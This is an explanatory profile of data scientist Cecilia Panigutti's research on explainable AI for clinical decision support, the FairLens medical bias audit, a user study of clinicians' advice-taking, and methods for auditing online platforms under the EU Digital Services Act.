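# Cecilia Panigutti: from explainable AI research in Pisa to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

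## Career: Turin, Pisa and the Joint Research Centre

Cecilia Panigutti is a data scientist who works on artificial intelligence systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. Her publications cover how to explain what these systems do, how to check them for harm, and what duties European Union law attaches to them. She studied physics in Turin, wrote a doctoral thesis in Pisa on AI for healthcare, and then joined the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science and knowledge service.

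Panigutti's doctoral work addressed the difficulty doctors face when they use medical software whose advice they cannot question. Electronic health records, wearable sensors and genetic tests now yield more data about a single patient than any doctor could read. To help, hospitals can use clinical decision support systems, software that advises health professionals on diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Many of these systems rely on models with millions of parameters. Doctors who get an unexpected suggestion from such a system cannot question it as they would a colleague, yet they must still justify the decision to the patient and answer for it if it goes wrong. Panigutti's later work on online platforms and legislation has a good deal in common with this doctoral work. Nearly all of the work was done with co-authors, so the methods and arguments in these papers usually belong to a group.

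### Physics, consulting and a doctorate in Pisa

Panigutti earned a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Turin in 2013 and a master's degree in physics of complex systems, with honours, in 2016. The master's thesis was on machine learning for predictive maintenance, which means using data to forecast when equipment will need repair. Panigutti then worked for a year, in 2016 and 2017, as a junior data scientist at aizoOn, a technology consultancy. These details come from *Panigutti Cecilia*, a profile page on the website of the KDD Lab in Pisa. KDD stands for "knowledge discovery and data mining", the search for patterns in large datasets, and the lab is a joint group of the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council (CNR).

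Panigutti's doctorate was in data science, in a programme run jointly by the Scuola Normale Superiore, the University of Pisa, the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, the CNR and the IMT school in nearby Lucca. Panigutti had an office in the University of Pisa's computer science department but submitted the thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, to the Scuola Normale, whose archive dates it 27 May 2022.

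The thesis's title page lists two supervisors, Dino Pedreschi and Giovanni Comandè, though the archive's record lists only Pedreschi. Their joint supervision shaped much of the thesis. Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, co-wrote all five of the publications behind it, and Comandè, a legal scholar at Sant'Anna, co-wrote the one on ethics and law. A third senior figure, Fosca Giannotti, helped lead the XAI project, which had European Research Council funding and also supported some of Panigutti's later work.

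The first paper, with Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and Pedreschi, appeared at a workshop in Honolulu in 2019. Later papers brought in new collaborators. Alan Perotti co-authored Doctor XAI (2020), a method for explaining predictions made from patients' records. Perotti, André Panisson and Paolo Bajardi all co-authored FairLens (2021), a procedure for auditing medical software. In the acknowledgements, Panigutti thanks Panisson and Bajardi for being present "since the very beginning of my professional growth". A 2023 paper gives Perotti's address as the CENTAI Institute in Turin, so the work was still connected to the city where Panigutti had studied.

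### Black boxes and two ways of opening them

In this literature, a black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Panigutti distinguishes two reasons for this. The model may be so complex that people learn almost nothing from its parameters, even when anyone can inspect them. Or a company may keep the source code, specifications and training data secret, in which case the model itself could be quite simple. Publishing the code would largely remove the secrecy but do little about the complexity.

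Some machine learning researchers argue that doctors are black boxes too, because no physician can list every factor behind a diagnosis. Panigutti answers that doctors still have an ethical duty to explain clinical decisions to patients and to be accountable for bad outcomes. Her answer establishes that somebody must be able to give reasons, but it leaves open how much of the machine's workings those reasons must include.

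One way to meet the demand is to avoid black boxes and build a model that is transparent by design. Linear models, decision trees and lists of if-then rules are the usual candidates, because a reader can trace how the inputs produce the output. Panigutti's main example is a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who predicted the risk of death from pneumonia with a model that adds up the effects of single variables and of pairs of variables. Each effect can be charted, and the charts showed that the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The data did not include the treatment those patients had received, so the effect of their care appeared in the model as an effect of asthma. Doctors who relied on the model might have sent home the patients who most needed attention. In a black box, the same mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

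The other way is to keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards. This is the main focus of explainable AI (XAI), a term popularised by a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. XAI methods explain to people why a model produced its output. Some need access to the model's internal values. Others are "model-agnostic", meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including a secret one.

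A common model-agnostic method for explaining a single prediction starts by assembling many similar cases, often by making small changes to the original, and recording the black box's prediction for each. It then trains a surrogate model, a simple model such as a decision tree, to reproduce those predictions. The tree's rules serve as a local explanation, which explains one prediction rather than the whole model. Its reliability depends first on fidelity, which is how often the surrogate's predictions match the black box's. High fidelity around one patient does not guarantee high fidelity around the next, so some researchers have tried merging many local explanations into one surrogate for the whole model.

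The value of the second route is disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, because analysts who go back and forth between the data and the problem tend to find a representation on which a simple model does as well as a complex one. If that is true in general, much of XAI is unnecessary, since simple models could have replaced the complex ones it explains. Panigutti concedes much of this and calls the transparent approach "always ideal", but she gives two cases where it fails. Building a competitive transparent model is particularly hard when the system must choose among many labels or assign several at once, as happens with patients who have several conditions. And an auditor examining someone else's proprietary software cannot choose what kind of model it contains. The second case is much stronger, because the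 first could weaken as transparent models improve, while the auditor would still have no choice of model.

### How law entered the doctorate

The thesis's chapter on ethics and law comes before the technical ones and builds on the text that Panigutti wrote with Monreale, Comandè and Pedreschi. It includes an imaginary case to show engineers that their technical choices are seldom only technical. A researcher designs a model to predict how long patients will survive after a liver transplant, so that surgeons can rank the candidates. The researcher has to choose a loss function, the quantity minimised in training, and that choice may inadvertently favour the young. The data come from a private American organisation, date from 1988 to 1996, and cover mostly white patients, with lower graft survival among black patients. The model is likely to learn to favour white candidates, without anyone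 intending it, even if the researcher deletes race from the data and race has no causal bearing on survival.

Panigutti then compares how three powers approach such problems. For the United States, the key text is a 2020 draft guidance from the Trump administration, which told federal agencies to avoid measures that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to weigh costs against benefits. There she worries about corporate power. Search companies can infer illnesses from what people type, the federal health privacy law was written for traditional medical records, and in a country without universal health care, someone might lose insurance or a job because of such an inference. In China, where a 2017 national plan gives AI a large part in caring for an ageing population, she worries about the state. She cites software that sorted citizens by their risk of coronavirus infection and issued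 codes that helped police enforce quarantine.

Panigutti describes the European Union's approach to AI as starting from fundamental rights. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to risk. Panigutti uses the European framework as the reference for the rest of her thesis because she considers it the most complete, and because EU digital rules also bind foreign companies that serve users in the EU.

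The comparison is schematic in places. It gives each power a one-line "conception of human being" (*homo economicus* for the Americans, a collectivist one for the Chinese, Kantian autonomy for the Europeans), and these labels are less convincing than the policy documents beside them. The comparison is also dated, because the American text was a draft and the AI Act that Panigutti analysed was a proposal, which the EU adopted with changes in 2024.

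Panigutti needed the exercise to produce a list of things to build and test in the rest of the thesis. The expert group's seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Panigutti selects three demands that XAI might help meet. Transparency is a full requirement. Auditability, which means that a system's algorithms, data and design can be assessed, is part of accountability. Human oversight, which means that people keep control over the process and can step in, is part of the first requirement. She leaves out robustness, privacy and the environment, which is reasonable because an explanation does little for any of them directly.

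Each of the three demands then gets its own chapter:

| Requirement | Question in the thesis | Work that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can XAI methods handle medical data, with its many labels, its sequences of visits and its coded vocabulary? | MARLENA, the method of the 2019 paper, and Doctor XAI |
| Auditability | Can an outsider find and explain bias in proprietary clinical software? | FairLens |
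| Human oversight | Do explanations change health professionals' trust in a system and their willingness to use it? | An online user study |

The thesis deliberately moves from a purely technical problem to one about people. This order also follows the expert group's guidelines, which distinguish the technical ability to understand how a system reaches a decision from the ability to explain how it influences the human who decides. Much XAI research addresses only the first, but the thesis also addresses the second, which is why it needed a user study.

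Panigutti's interest in law continued after her thesis. On 13 June 2022, seventeen days after the thesis's date in the archive, a workshop called "Imagining the AI Landscape after the AI Act" took place in Amsterdam, alongside the first International Conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence. The Act was still a proposal and would be adopted two years later. Panigutti edited the workshop's proceedings with Desara Dushi, Francesca Naretto and Francesca Pratesi, according to her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

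### The Joint Research Centre

It is uncertain when Panigutti moved to the JRC. The earliest firm evidence is a report on technical standards for the AI Act by Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, which became available on 9 January 2023 and lists her as the last of its ten authors. Such a report takes time to write, so she had probably arrived during 2022.

The JRC does research for the rest of the Commission. Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) describe its task as providing "independent, evidence-based science for policy", which in practice means giving evidence to the officials who draft and apply EU rules. Since 2023 it has also hosted the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), set up in response to the Digital Services Act (DSA). This 2022 EU regulation on online services makes the largest platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risks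 they pose to society. The Commission supervises those companies and enforces the rules itself, so it needs people who can tell how a recommendation algorithm behaves. ECAT provides that expertise, working closely with the Commission's department for digital policy. Its staff analyse transparency, assess risks and propose new methods (Sundorph and Pena Fernandez, 2024).

Panigutti co-authored a presentation of ECAT with Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024), which connects her with the centre but does not establish what her position was. Delia Fano Yela, a former colleague who shares several publications with her, gives more detail about one such job on the *About me* page of a personal website. She describes doing research for the enforcement of the DSA and preparatory work on standards for the AI Act as a member of both the JRC and ECAT. Panigutti's own papers from these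 years fall into much the same two areas.

*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (December 2023), by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, returned to Doctor XAI and the question of how to present its output to health professionals. The article still lists Panigutti at the University of Pisa, as well as at the JRC's site in Ispra, northern Italy. It includes a note that the views expressed are not an official position of the Commission.

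*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, a paper on auditing platforms by Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, carries a similar disclaimer. It appeared in June 2025. Two of its five authors had left the JRC by then, and a footnote explains that they did the work while employed there. Panigutti's name has no such footnote, only the Ispra address, which is fair evidence that she was still at the JRC in mid-2025. The paper does not give her job title.

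## Explaining a medical prediction and testing whether it helps

Transparency, one of the thesis's three requirements, means explaining a model's prediction for a single patient. A black box uses a hospital's record of the patient's past visits to predict the diagnoses at the next one, and a doctor wants to know why it predicted them. Panigutti's methods explain the prediction with a rule, which lists some conditions that the record meets and the diagnoses the model predicts when those conditions hold. The rule comes from a surrogate model trained on similar cases.

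The quality of the rule depends largely on how those cases are chosen. They need to be close to the patient, because a small decision tree can approximate a complicated model only over a small region. The black box's predictions also need to differ among them, because otherwise the tree has nothing to separate and the rule is empty.

### From MARLENA to Doctor XAI

MARLENA, the 2019 method, explains models that assign several labels at once. With 14 possible labels there are 16,384 combinations, so no small set of similar cases can cover them all. MARLENA picks real cases that resemble the original both in their features and in the labels the model gives them. It then creates 1,000 artificial cases, drawing each feature's value from its distribution among those similar cases, has the model label them, and fits a decision tree to the result. The path the original case follows through the tree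 becomes the rule. Panigutti and her co-authors tested the method on data about yeast genes, women's healthcare needs and clinical notes. The rules had between 1.4 and 5.4 conditions on average, against 5.7 to 16.3 for a single tree imitating the whole model. On the women's healthcare data, however, MARLENA reproduced only 81% to 95% of the model's labels for the cases being explained, while the single tree reproduced 99%.

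Looking for neighbours with similar labels made no noticeable difference, although the team had expected it to help. Doctor XAI therefore compares only the records themselves. A more serious weakness of MARLENA is that it varies each feature independently, which can produce patients who could not exist. It also needs a table with one row per case, whereas a medical history is a sequence of visits.

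Doctor XAI (2020) deals with both problems. It works on records in which each visit is a list of codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The codes form a hierarchy, with disease in general at the root and progressively narrower families of disease below it. Code 276, for example, covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and includes 276.2, acidosis.

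The method begins by finding the patients in the dataset whose histories are most like the one in question. A simple comparison of codes would treat food poisoning, a broken hand and a broken wrist as equally different from one another. Doctor XAI instead uses the Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on where two codes meet in the hierarchy:

similarity = 2s / (a + b + 2s)

Here *s* is the number of steps from the root down to the closest ancestor the two codes share, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of steps from that ancestor down to each code. The closest shared ancestor of codes 276.1 and 276.2 is 276, which is three steps below the root and one step above each code. Their similarity is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Two codes that share only the root have a similarity of 0.

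Doctor XAI compares two visits by finding the edits with the lowest total weight that turn one list of codes into the other. Swapping one code for another has a weight of 1 minus their similarity, and adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1. Dynamic time warping then lines up the two patients' visits, stretching one history against the other where necessary. Two people with the same course of illness can therefore count as close even if one went to hospital more often.

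Next, Doctor XAI makes artificial patients by altering these neighbours. It picks one code at random from a neighbour's record and removes every code in the same family. In the thesis's example the pick is 276.4, a mixed acid-base balance disorder, so everything under 276 goes:

| Visit | Codes in the record | Codes after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
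| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

Removing 276.4 alone would have left acidosis in the record twice, and the black box might well have made the same prediction from that. Removing the whole family tests whether this general kind of disorder affects the prediction. It also reduces the possible combinations of removals from 128 to eight, because the record has seven different codes but only three families.

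As in MARLENA, the black box then labels the artificial cases and a decision tree learns from them. An ordinary tree cannot take a sequence of visits as input, so Doctor XAI turns each code into a number. A code gets 0.5 if it appears in the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. In the original record, 276.2 appears in the fourth and first visits, so it gets 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625. Each visit's weight is half that of the next visit, so no two sets of visits produce the same total, and the tree loses no information about when a diagnosis occurred.

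The last step is to follow the patient's path through the tree and write down each condition along it. In the co-design paper, Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a patient for whom the model predicted an acute myocardial infarction (heart attack). The rule has three conditions: the value for past coronary angioplasty is above 0.3125, the value for coronary atherosclerosis is above 0.375, and the value for diabetic nerve damage is at most 0.34375. Few doctors could use a rule in this form, so the software rewrites it. The angioplasty and atherosclerosis conditions each become "diagnosed at least once in the last two visits", and the nerve damage condition becomes "not diagnosed in the last visit".

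This translation makes the rule easier to read but slightly looser than the tree's version, and the tree itself only imitates the black box. For example, a patient whose only record of angioplasty was at the second-to-last visit fits the sentence, but their value of 0.25 falls below the tree's threshold of 0.3125.

### How closely the rule follows the model

For the main experiment, Panigutti used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and kept the 7,499 patients with at least two visits. The black box was Doctor AI, a neural network that Edward Choi and colleagues published in 2016. It processes a patient's visits in order and predicts which of 272 groups of diagnoses will appear at the next visit. Panigutti retrained it on the Boston data and explained its ten highest-ranked predictions for each of 1,000 patients.

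Because each prediction consists of several labels, fidelity here is an F1 score. It combines the share of the tree's labels that the black box also gave with the share of the black box's labels that the tree found. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The averages depended on how the method used the hierarchy and on how many real neighbours it started from:

| Use of the ICD-9 hierarchy | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
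|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and altering neighbours | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Finding neighbours only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The full method did best throughout, though its lead almost disappeared with 50 neighbours. Panigutti concludes that the hierarchy helps both in finding neighbours and in altering them, but the figures support the second claim much better than the first. With 10 neighbours, using the hierarchy only to find them gave a lower score than not using it at all. Part of the gain may also come from the test, which scored the trees on artificial patients held back from training. Removing whole families of codes produces less varied patients than changing every value at random, and the less varied patients may be easier for a tree to predict.

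In the co-design paper, Panigutti and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer and larger MIMIC-IV dataset, with 43,697 patients, and explained predictions for 1,000 people with common heart conditions. With 10 neighbours, fidelity was still higher with the hierarchy (0.90) than without it (0.80).

Doctor AI did not perform very well on the first dataset. Its top ten predictions included 35% of the diagnoses that patients went on to receive, compared with 38% for a baseline that listed each patient's most frequent past diagnoses. Doctor AI did much better than the baseline when each could make thirty predictions. Panigutti replies that the experiment tests how well the tree imitates the model, whatever the model's quality. That is a fair defence of the method, but a doctor would gain little from faithful explanations of predictions this weak.

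Even when average agreement is high, the surrogate can disagree with the black box about the patient whose prediction it is meant to explain. This is the worst case, because the rule then gives reasons for a prediction the black box never made. Panigutti checks for this with a measure called "hit", the share of labels on which the two agree for that patient, and reports averages between 0.98 and 1.00 with 10 neighbours. But the baseline is also high. With 272 possible labels and only ten predicted by the black box, a tree that predicted none would still score 0.96. Software could compare the two predictions and withhold the rule when they differ. It would be much harder to detect a tree that reaches the same answer as the black box for different reasons, because fidelity measures only whether the answers match.

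MARLENA generates its artificial patients at random, so a second run may produce a different rule for the same person. Panigutti suggests merging the rules from many runs, which would take much more computing time, but did not test how stable the explanations were. Predictions for patients with unusual histories are also harder to explain, because even their nearest neighbours may be quite different from them. On the women's healthcare data, where cases were far apart, MARLENA's fidelity to two of the three black boxes fell to about 0.6 on the real neighbours. For some clinical notes, the black box assigned the same labels to every artificial case, so MARLENA could not produce a rule.

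### Testing explanations on health professionals

None of these measures involves a doctor or nurse, so for *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with healthcare workers. They recruited participants through the research platform Prolific and paid them £6.20 each. They kept 28 of the 31 participants: 20 nurses, five doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher.

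Each participant saw a patient's history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance of an acute myocardial infarction in the near future. They then saw the system's advice and gave a final estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, one with each interface, and the order of the interfaces was random.

One interface showed past diagnoses as grey dots, arranged by visit, with Doctor AI's prediction beside them. The other added Doctor XAI's explanation. Diagnoses that had counted towards the prediction turned blue, yellow dots marked absent conditions that would have changed it, and a short text summarised the reasons.

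The main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves after they receive the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose a nurse first estimates 40%, the system's advice amounts to 100%, and the nurse's final estimate is 55%. The nurse has moved 15 points out of 60, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The score is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The formula doesn't account for direction, so a nurse who moved away from the advice, from 40% to 25%, would also score 0.25.

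With the advice alone, the median weight was 0, which means that at least half the participants did not change their estimate. With the explanation it was 0.31. The team also asked how confident participants were in each estimate, whether they would want to use the system, and how far they trusted it. On these three measures the two interfaces did not differ significantly. The co-design paper reports the same comparison for a larger group of 41, including 11 doctors and 26 nurses:

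| Measure | 28 participants | 41 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice, advice alone | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight of advice, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| p-value, weight of advice | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| p-value, change in confidence | 0.869 | 0.566 |
| p-value, intention to use | 0.076 | 0.231 |
| p-value, stated trust | 0.881 | 0.461 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The larger group of 41 very likely includes the original 28, so it is probably not an independent repetition. Both groups include one dietetic assistant and one ambulance call dispatcher, and several of the same comments appear in both accounts.

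The explanation therefore changed participants' behavior but not their stated opinions of the system. Panigutti suggests that it suited them poorly because researchers design most such explanations for debugging models, not for clinicians. In the smaller group, participants who rated the explanation more highly also reported more trust in the system (a correlation of 0.77) and a stronger intention to use it (0.67). Better explanations might therefore raise both, although people who already liked the system may have rated everything about it more generously. Written comments pointed to another obstacle, as many participants seemed to fear that AI would replace them even though the experiment presented it as an adviser.

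### Justified reliance or over-reliance

Panigutti and colleagues treat the higher weight of advice as a sign of implicit trust, but their experiment cannot show whether that trust was justified. They chose only patients whose heart attack Doctor AI had correctly predicted, so that its accuracy would not complicate the comparison. As a result, anyone who moved towards the advice also moved towards the right answer. A careful clinician who found the reasons convincing would get the same score as a careless one who deferred to the machine. Telling them apart would have required some wrong advice, which the careful clinician should resist.

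Doctor AI's advice was also cruder than the participants' estimates, because its output in this test was only a yes or a no, and the team counted a yes as 100%. No sensible clinician would call a future heart attack certain from a list of old diagnoses, so it is unclear how much weight participants should have given even correct advice. A larger shift also doesn't necessarily mean that participants trusted the system. The coloured dots may have drawn their attention to diagnoses they had overlooked, and they may then have changed their estimates for medical reasons. A third interface with randomly coloured dots would have helped to separate these possibilities.

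Participants gave more weight to advice that came with an explanation, even though most found the explanation unsatisfying. Panigutti sees this as a possible case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. That would weaken human oversight, which requires people to notice when the system is wrong.

Later research has also tested wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey of existing research on a question), describes a clinician study that deliberately varied whether the recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the study was also one of three, out of eleven in that part of the review, with signs of over-reliance or related biases, especially when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

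A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also reports mixed results. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their decisions became substantially worse when the system was wrong. The 2022 experiment used only correct advice, so it could have detected only the benefit.

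The quality of the explanation seems to matter too. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, but that confusing or demanding ones can have no effect or even reduce it. These findings fit the unchanged trust ratings in Panigutti's experiment but not the larger shift in estimates, which suggests that trust questionnaires poorly predict how far people will follow a system.

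### Redesigning the interface

The co-design paper uses the participants' comments to improve the interface. Almost all of them preferred having an explanation, but many found this one hard work. One complained of "slight information overload", and another had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that the decision took longer. Several disliked the ICD-9 codes and asked for ordinary language. Others wanted to see the time between visits, or the patient's age, weight and family history. Many asked how reliable the system was.

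Panigutti and colleagues responded by showing the information in stages. The new interface opens with a card for each patient, showing their name and risk of heart attack, and highlights high-risk patients. The doctor can click for basic details such as age. An explanation appears only if the doctor asks for one, first as a sentence without codes, then as a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and finally as the full history. The codes appear only when the doctor points at a diagnosis in the full history.

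The redesign addresses the complaints about clutter and codes but not the question about reliability. Doctor AI gave no measure of its uncertainty, so the interface had none to display. This is a serious gap, because someone deciding whether to follow advice needs to know how often it is wrong. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) cites work that calls for rigorous validation of medical AI as a more direct way to achieve what explanations are supposed to achieve.

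The new layout could encourage over-reliance. Participants in the experiment had to make their own estimate before they saw the system's, but the redesigned interface shows the system's risk assessment first, and a busy doctor could accept it without opening anything else. Panigutti and her colleagues cite research suggesting that a system may need to make its users think before they accept its advice.

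Ten members of the team then compared the two interfaces using seven of Jakob Nielsen's ten usability principles. They left out the three on preventing errors, recovering from them and providing help, because the prototype did too little for these to apply. They judged the new version clearer, better organised and easier to use, though one evaluator had trouble finding the button for returning up the page. Another found the wording too technical, which the team attributed to the evaluators' lack of medical training. The healthcare workers commented on the first version but did not evaluate the second, so "co-design" is a generous name for this process. The team accepts that finding out how the new interface affects trust and decisions may take a fuller assessment with health professionals.

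## Auditing a system for harm: hospitals and online platforms

A doctor can use an explanation to question one prediction, but a hospital about to buy a clinical decision support system needs to know whether the system fails some groups of patients more than others. The seller may not share the code or the training data, so finding out from outside requires an algorithm audit, a structured investigation of the harms or risks an algorithm causes in use. Panigutti has worked on such audits for hospitals, with FairLens, and for online platforms, with the 2025 paper on audits under the DSA.

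### FairLens: auditing with a hospital's own records

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) is meant for users such as the head of a large hospital's IT department. This person cannot look inside the system but can send it any number of patient histories. The hospital's archive also contains doctors' diagnoses from each later visit, so the auditor can compare the system's predictions with them without the seller's help.

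The team simulated such an audit, using Doctor AI as the commercial product. They trained it on part of the MIMIC-IV database and used the records of another 8,739 patients as the hospital's archive. Doctor AI's inputs did not include a patient's ethnicity, gender or insurance, so any difference between groups had to come from their medical histories.

FairLens first divides the visits by gender, ethnicity, age and type of insurance, which is a rough sign of income. It treats every visit after a patient's first as a separate case, because people grow older and change insurers. Groups can be as broad as all women or as narrow as Asian women aged 25 to 45 on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The audit covered 340 groups.

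Next, FairLens gives each group a disparity score. It takes the 30 diagnoses Doctor AI ranks as most likely at each visit and compares how often each diagnosis appears in the group's predictions and in its records. The score is the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one into the other. Because the score compares totals for the group, individual errors can cancel out. If Doctor AI predicted diabetes for a patient with asthma and asthma for a patient with diabetes, the group's totals would still be correct even though both predictions were wrong.

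Small groups can also get extreme scores by luck. An earlier version, Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues' *FairLens* preprint (2020), drew attention to young Black men on Medicaid, a group of only 16, for whom Doctor AI predicted mood disorders too often and schizophrenia too rarely. For the published version, the team drew 1,000 random samples of each group size, ignoring demographics, and flagged the groups that scored higher than 95% of the samples of their size. Chance alone would flag about 17 of the 340 groups, so a flag is a reason to investigate further, not proof of bias. The team also sorted the groups into nine size ranges and listed the worst group in each. Seven of those nine groups consisted of patients over 65.

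One flagged group was Asian patients over 65, with 286 visits. To see what goes wrong in a group, FairLens subtracts each diagnosis's share of the records from its share of the predictions. For these patients, Doctor AI predicted high blood pressure too often, as it did for other groups, and heart valve disorders too rarely, by 0.7 percentage points. Hepatitis and some joint disorders had slightly larger shortfalls, but the team followed up the valve disorders because they can be severe and need surgery.

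Doctor AI had missed a valve disorder in 19 cases. FairLens used Doctor XAI to explain each miss, which produced 19 rules averaging ten conditions each. Another method, GlocalX, merged these into five rules averaging eight conditions, and FairLens turned them into sentences. For 13 cases, the explanation was that the patient had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at the last visit. Atrial fibrillation often accompanies valve disease, so Doctor AI may be relying on it too heavily.

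The explanation for five other cases is much less useful. It lists eleven conditions, among them a rare skin lymphoma, a history of breast cancer and a do-not-resuscitate order. Five elderly people are unlikely to share all eleven. FairLens treats each visit as a separate case, so these may be five visits by one person.

The example does not establish a bias against Asian patients, because it does not show how often Doctor AI misses valve disorders in other people over 65. Panigutti and colleagues leave it to the auditor to decide whether a difference between groups has a medical justification.

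### Testing FairLens on a known bias

To check that the disparity score can detect a real bias, the team deliberately introduced one into the training data. They removed 90% of the patients whose insurance was "other" and trained Doctor AI on the rest. These patients had neither Medicaid nor Medicare (the US public insurance mainly for older people). The team also trained a baseline model on a random sample of the same size with the original mix of patients, so that any difference between the two models would come from the mix of patients and not from the amount of data.

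| Result on the same test patients | Baseline model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true diagnoses among the top 30 predictions | 0.683 | 0.671 |
| Average rank of groups with other insurance | 111 | 94 |
| Average rank of groups on Medicare | 108 | 119 |
| Average rank of groups on Medicaid | 144 | 155 |

A lower rank means a larger disparity. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and standard accuracy measures for each insurance type stayed almost constant or fell slightly. The disparity score for patients with other insurance rose clearly, and they replaced Medicare patients as the worst-served. FairLens also detected a side effect of the experiment. Removing those patients from the training data had also removed almost everyone aged 15 or under, and these children were among the groups with the highest disparity scores.

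The test shows that the score can reveal a gap in the training data that would not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. But the gap was huge, with 47% of the test patients in the 2020 version having other insurance. Real biases may be far subtler. The team tried only one kind of bias on one model and did not test whether the explanations identify the true cause of an error. They also did not test whether hospital staff would draw the right conclusions from the report, though they planned to study this with a panel of experts.

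A more basic limit is that FairLens treats the hospital's past diagnoses as correct. If doctors have long overlooked a disease in one group and the model has learned to do the same, its predictions match the records and the group gets a low score, which signals no problem. Panigutti and her co-authors discuss the opposite case, in which a high score leads the auditor to find a bias in the hospital's records. Even then, FairLens cannot determine whether a problem began in the training data, the algorithm or the choice of what to predict.

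### What the Digital Services Act requires

FairLens needs unlimited queries and a record of the right answers, and someone investigating a social network usually has neither. Companies restrict automated access, every user sees a different feed, and no archive records what a harmless feed would have contained. The DSA helps investigators somewhat by placing duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

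Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", and harm to elections, public security, minors and health. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

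Under Article 37, the companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The European Union's rules for these audits require auditors to have a "high, but not absolute, level of confidence" that they have missed no errors or omissions. The audit covers everything from paperwork to governance and may include an algorithm audit.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, and those who pass a vetting procedure can request data that the public cannot see. The detailed rules for vetted access are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, dated 1 July 2025, six days after Panigutti's team presented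 their paper in Athens.

### Four designs for investigating a platform

Panigutti and colleagues set out to connect these duties with existing research on algorithm auditing, which grew out of field experiments on discrimination. They started from well-known papers, searched Google Scholar and Scopus for the risks and systems named in the DSA, and found about 300 studies, including journalism and reports by campaign groups. They chose 40 for full review, each of which proposed or applied a method for investigating a platform's algorithms, and added more from the references. They sorted the studies by purpose into four designs.

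A *risk-uncovering study* reveals an unknown problem, usually after someone notices it by chance. Users of Booking.com, for example, noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by submitting different scores, then changed how they wrote reviews to warn others. The evidence from such studies ranges from personal anecdotes to systematic investigations by journalists.

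In a *reverse engineering study*, researchers change one input at a time to learn what affects an algorithm's output. Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman did this on TikTok with matched pairs of automated accounts that differed in language, location or behaviour. Following another account changed the recommendations most. Such experiments measure how the system works, but a strong effect on recommendations is not in itself a harm.

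An *interface design study* examines how the layout of a service shapes what people do, because the algorithm uses their behaviour as input. Munn and colleagues studied YouTube's comment section, where people could post anonymously, the comments with the most engagement appeared at the top, and a downvote did not cancel an upvote. They concluded that this design rewarded provocation. The evidence from such studies is mostly qualitative and relies on expert judgement, sometimes supported by interviews or by watching people use the service.

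A *risk-measuring study* estimates how much an algorithm contributes to a particular harm. Eslam Hussein and colleagues, for example, had automated accounts watch YouTube videos that promoted or debunked conspiracy theories. They then counted the misleading videos YouTube recommended to each account, using labels assigned by people. Such studies can give statistically robust evidence if researchers control for other influences, such as the browser or earlier viewing.

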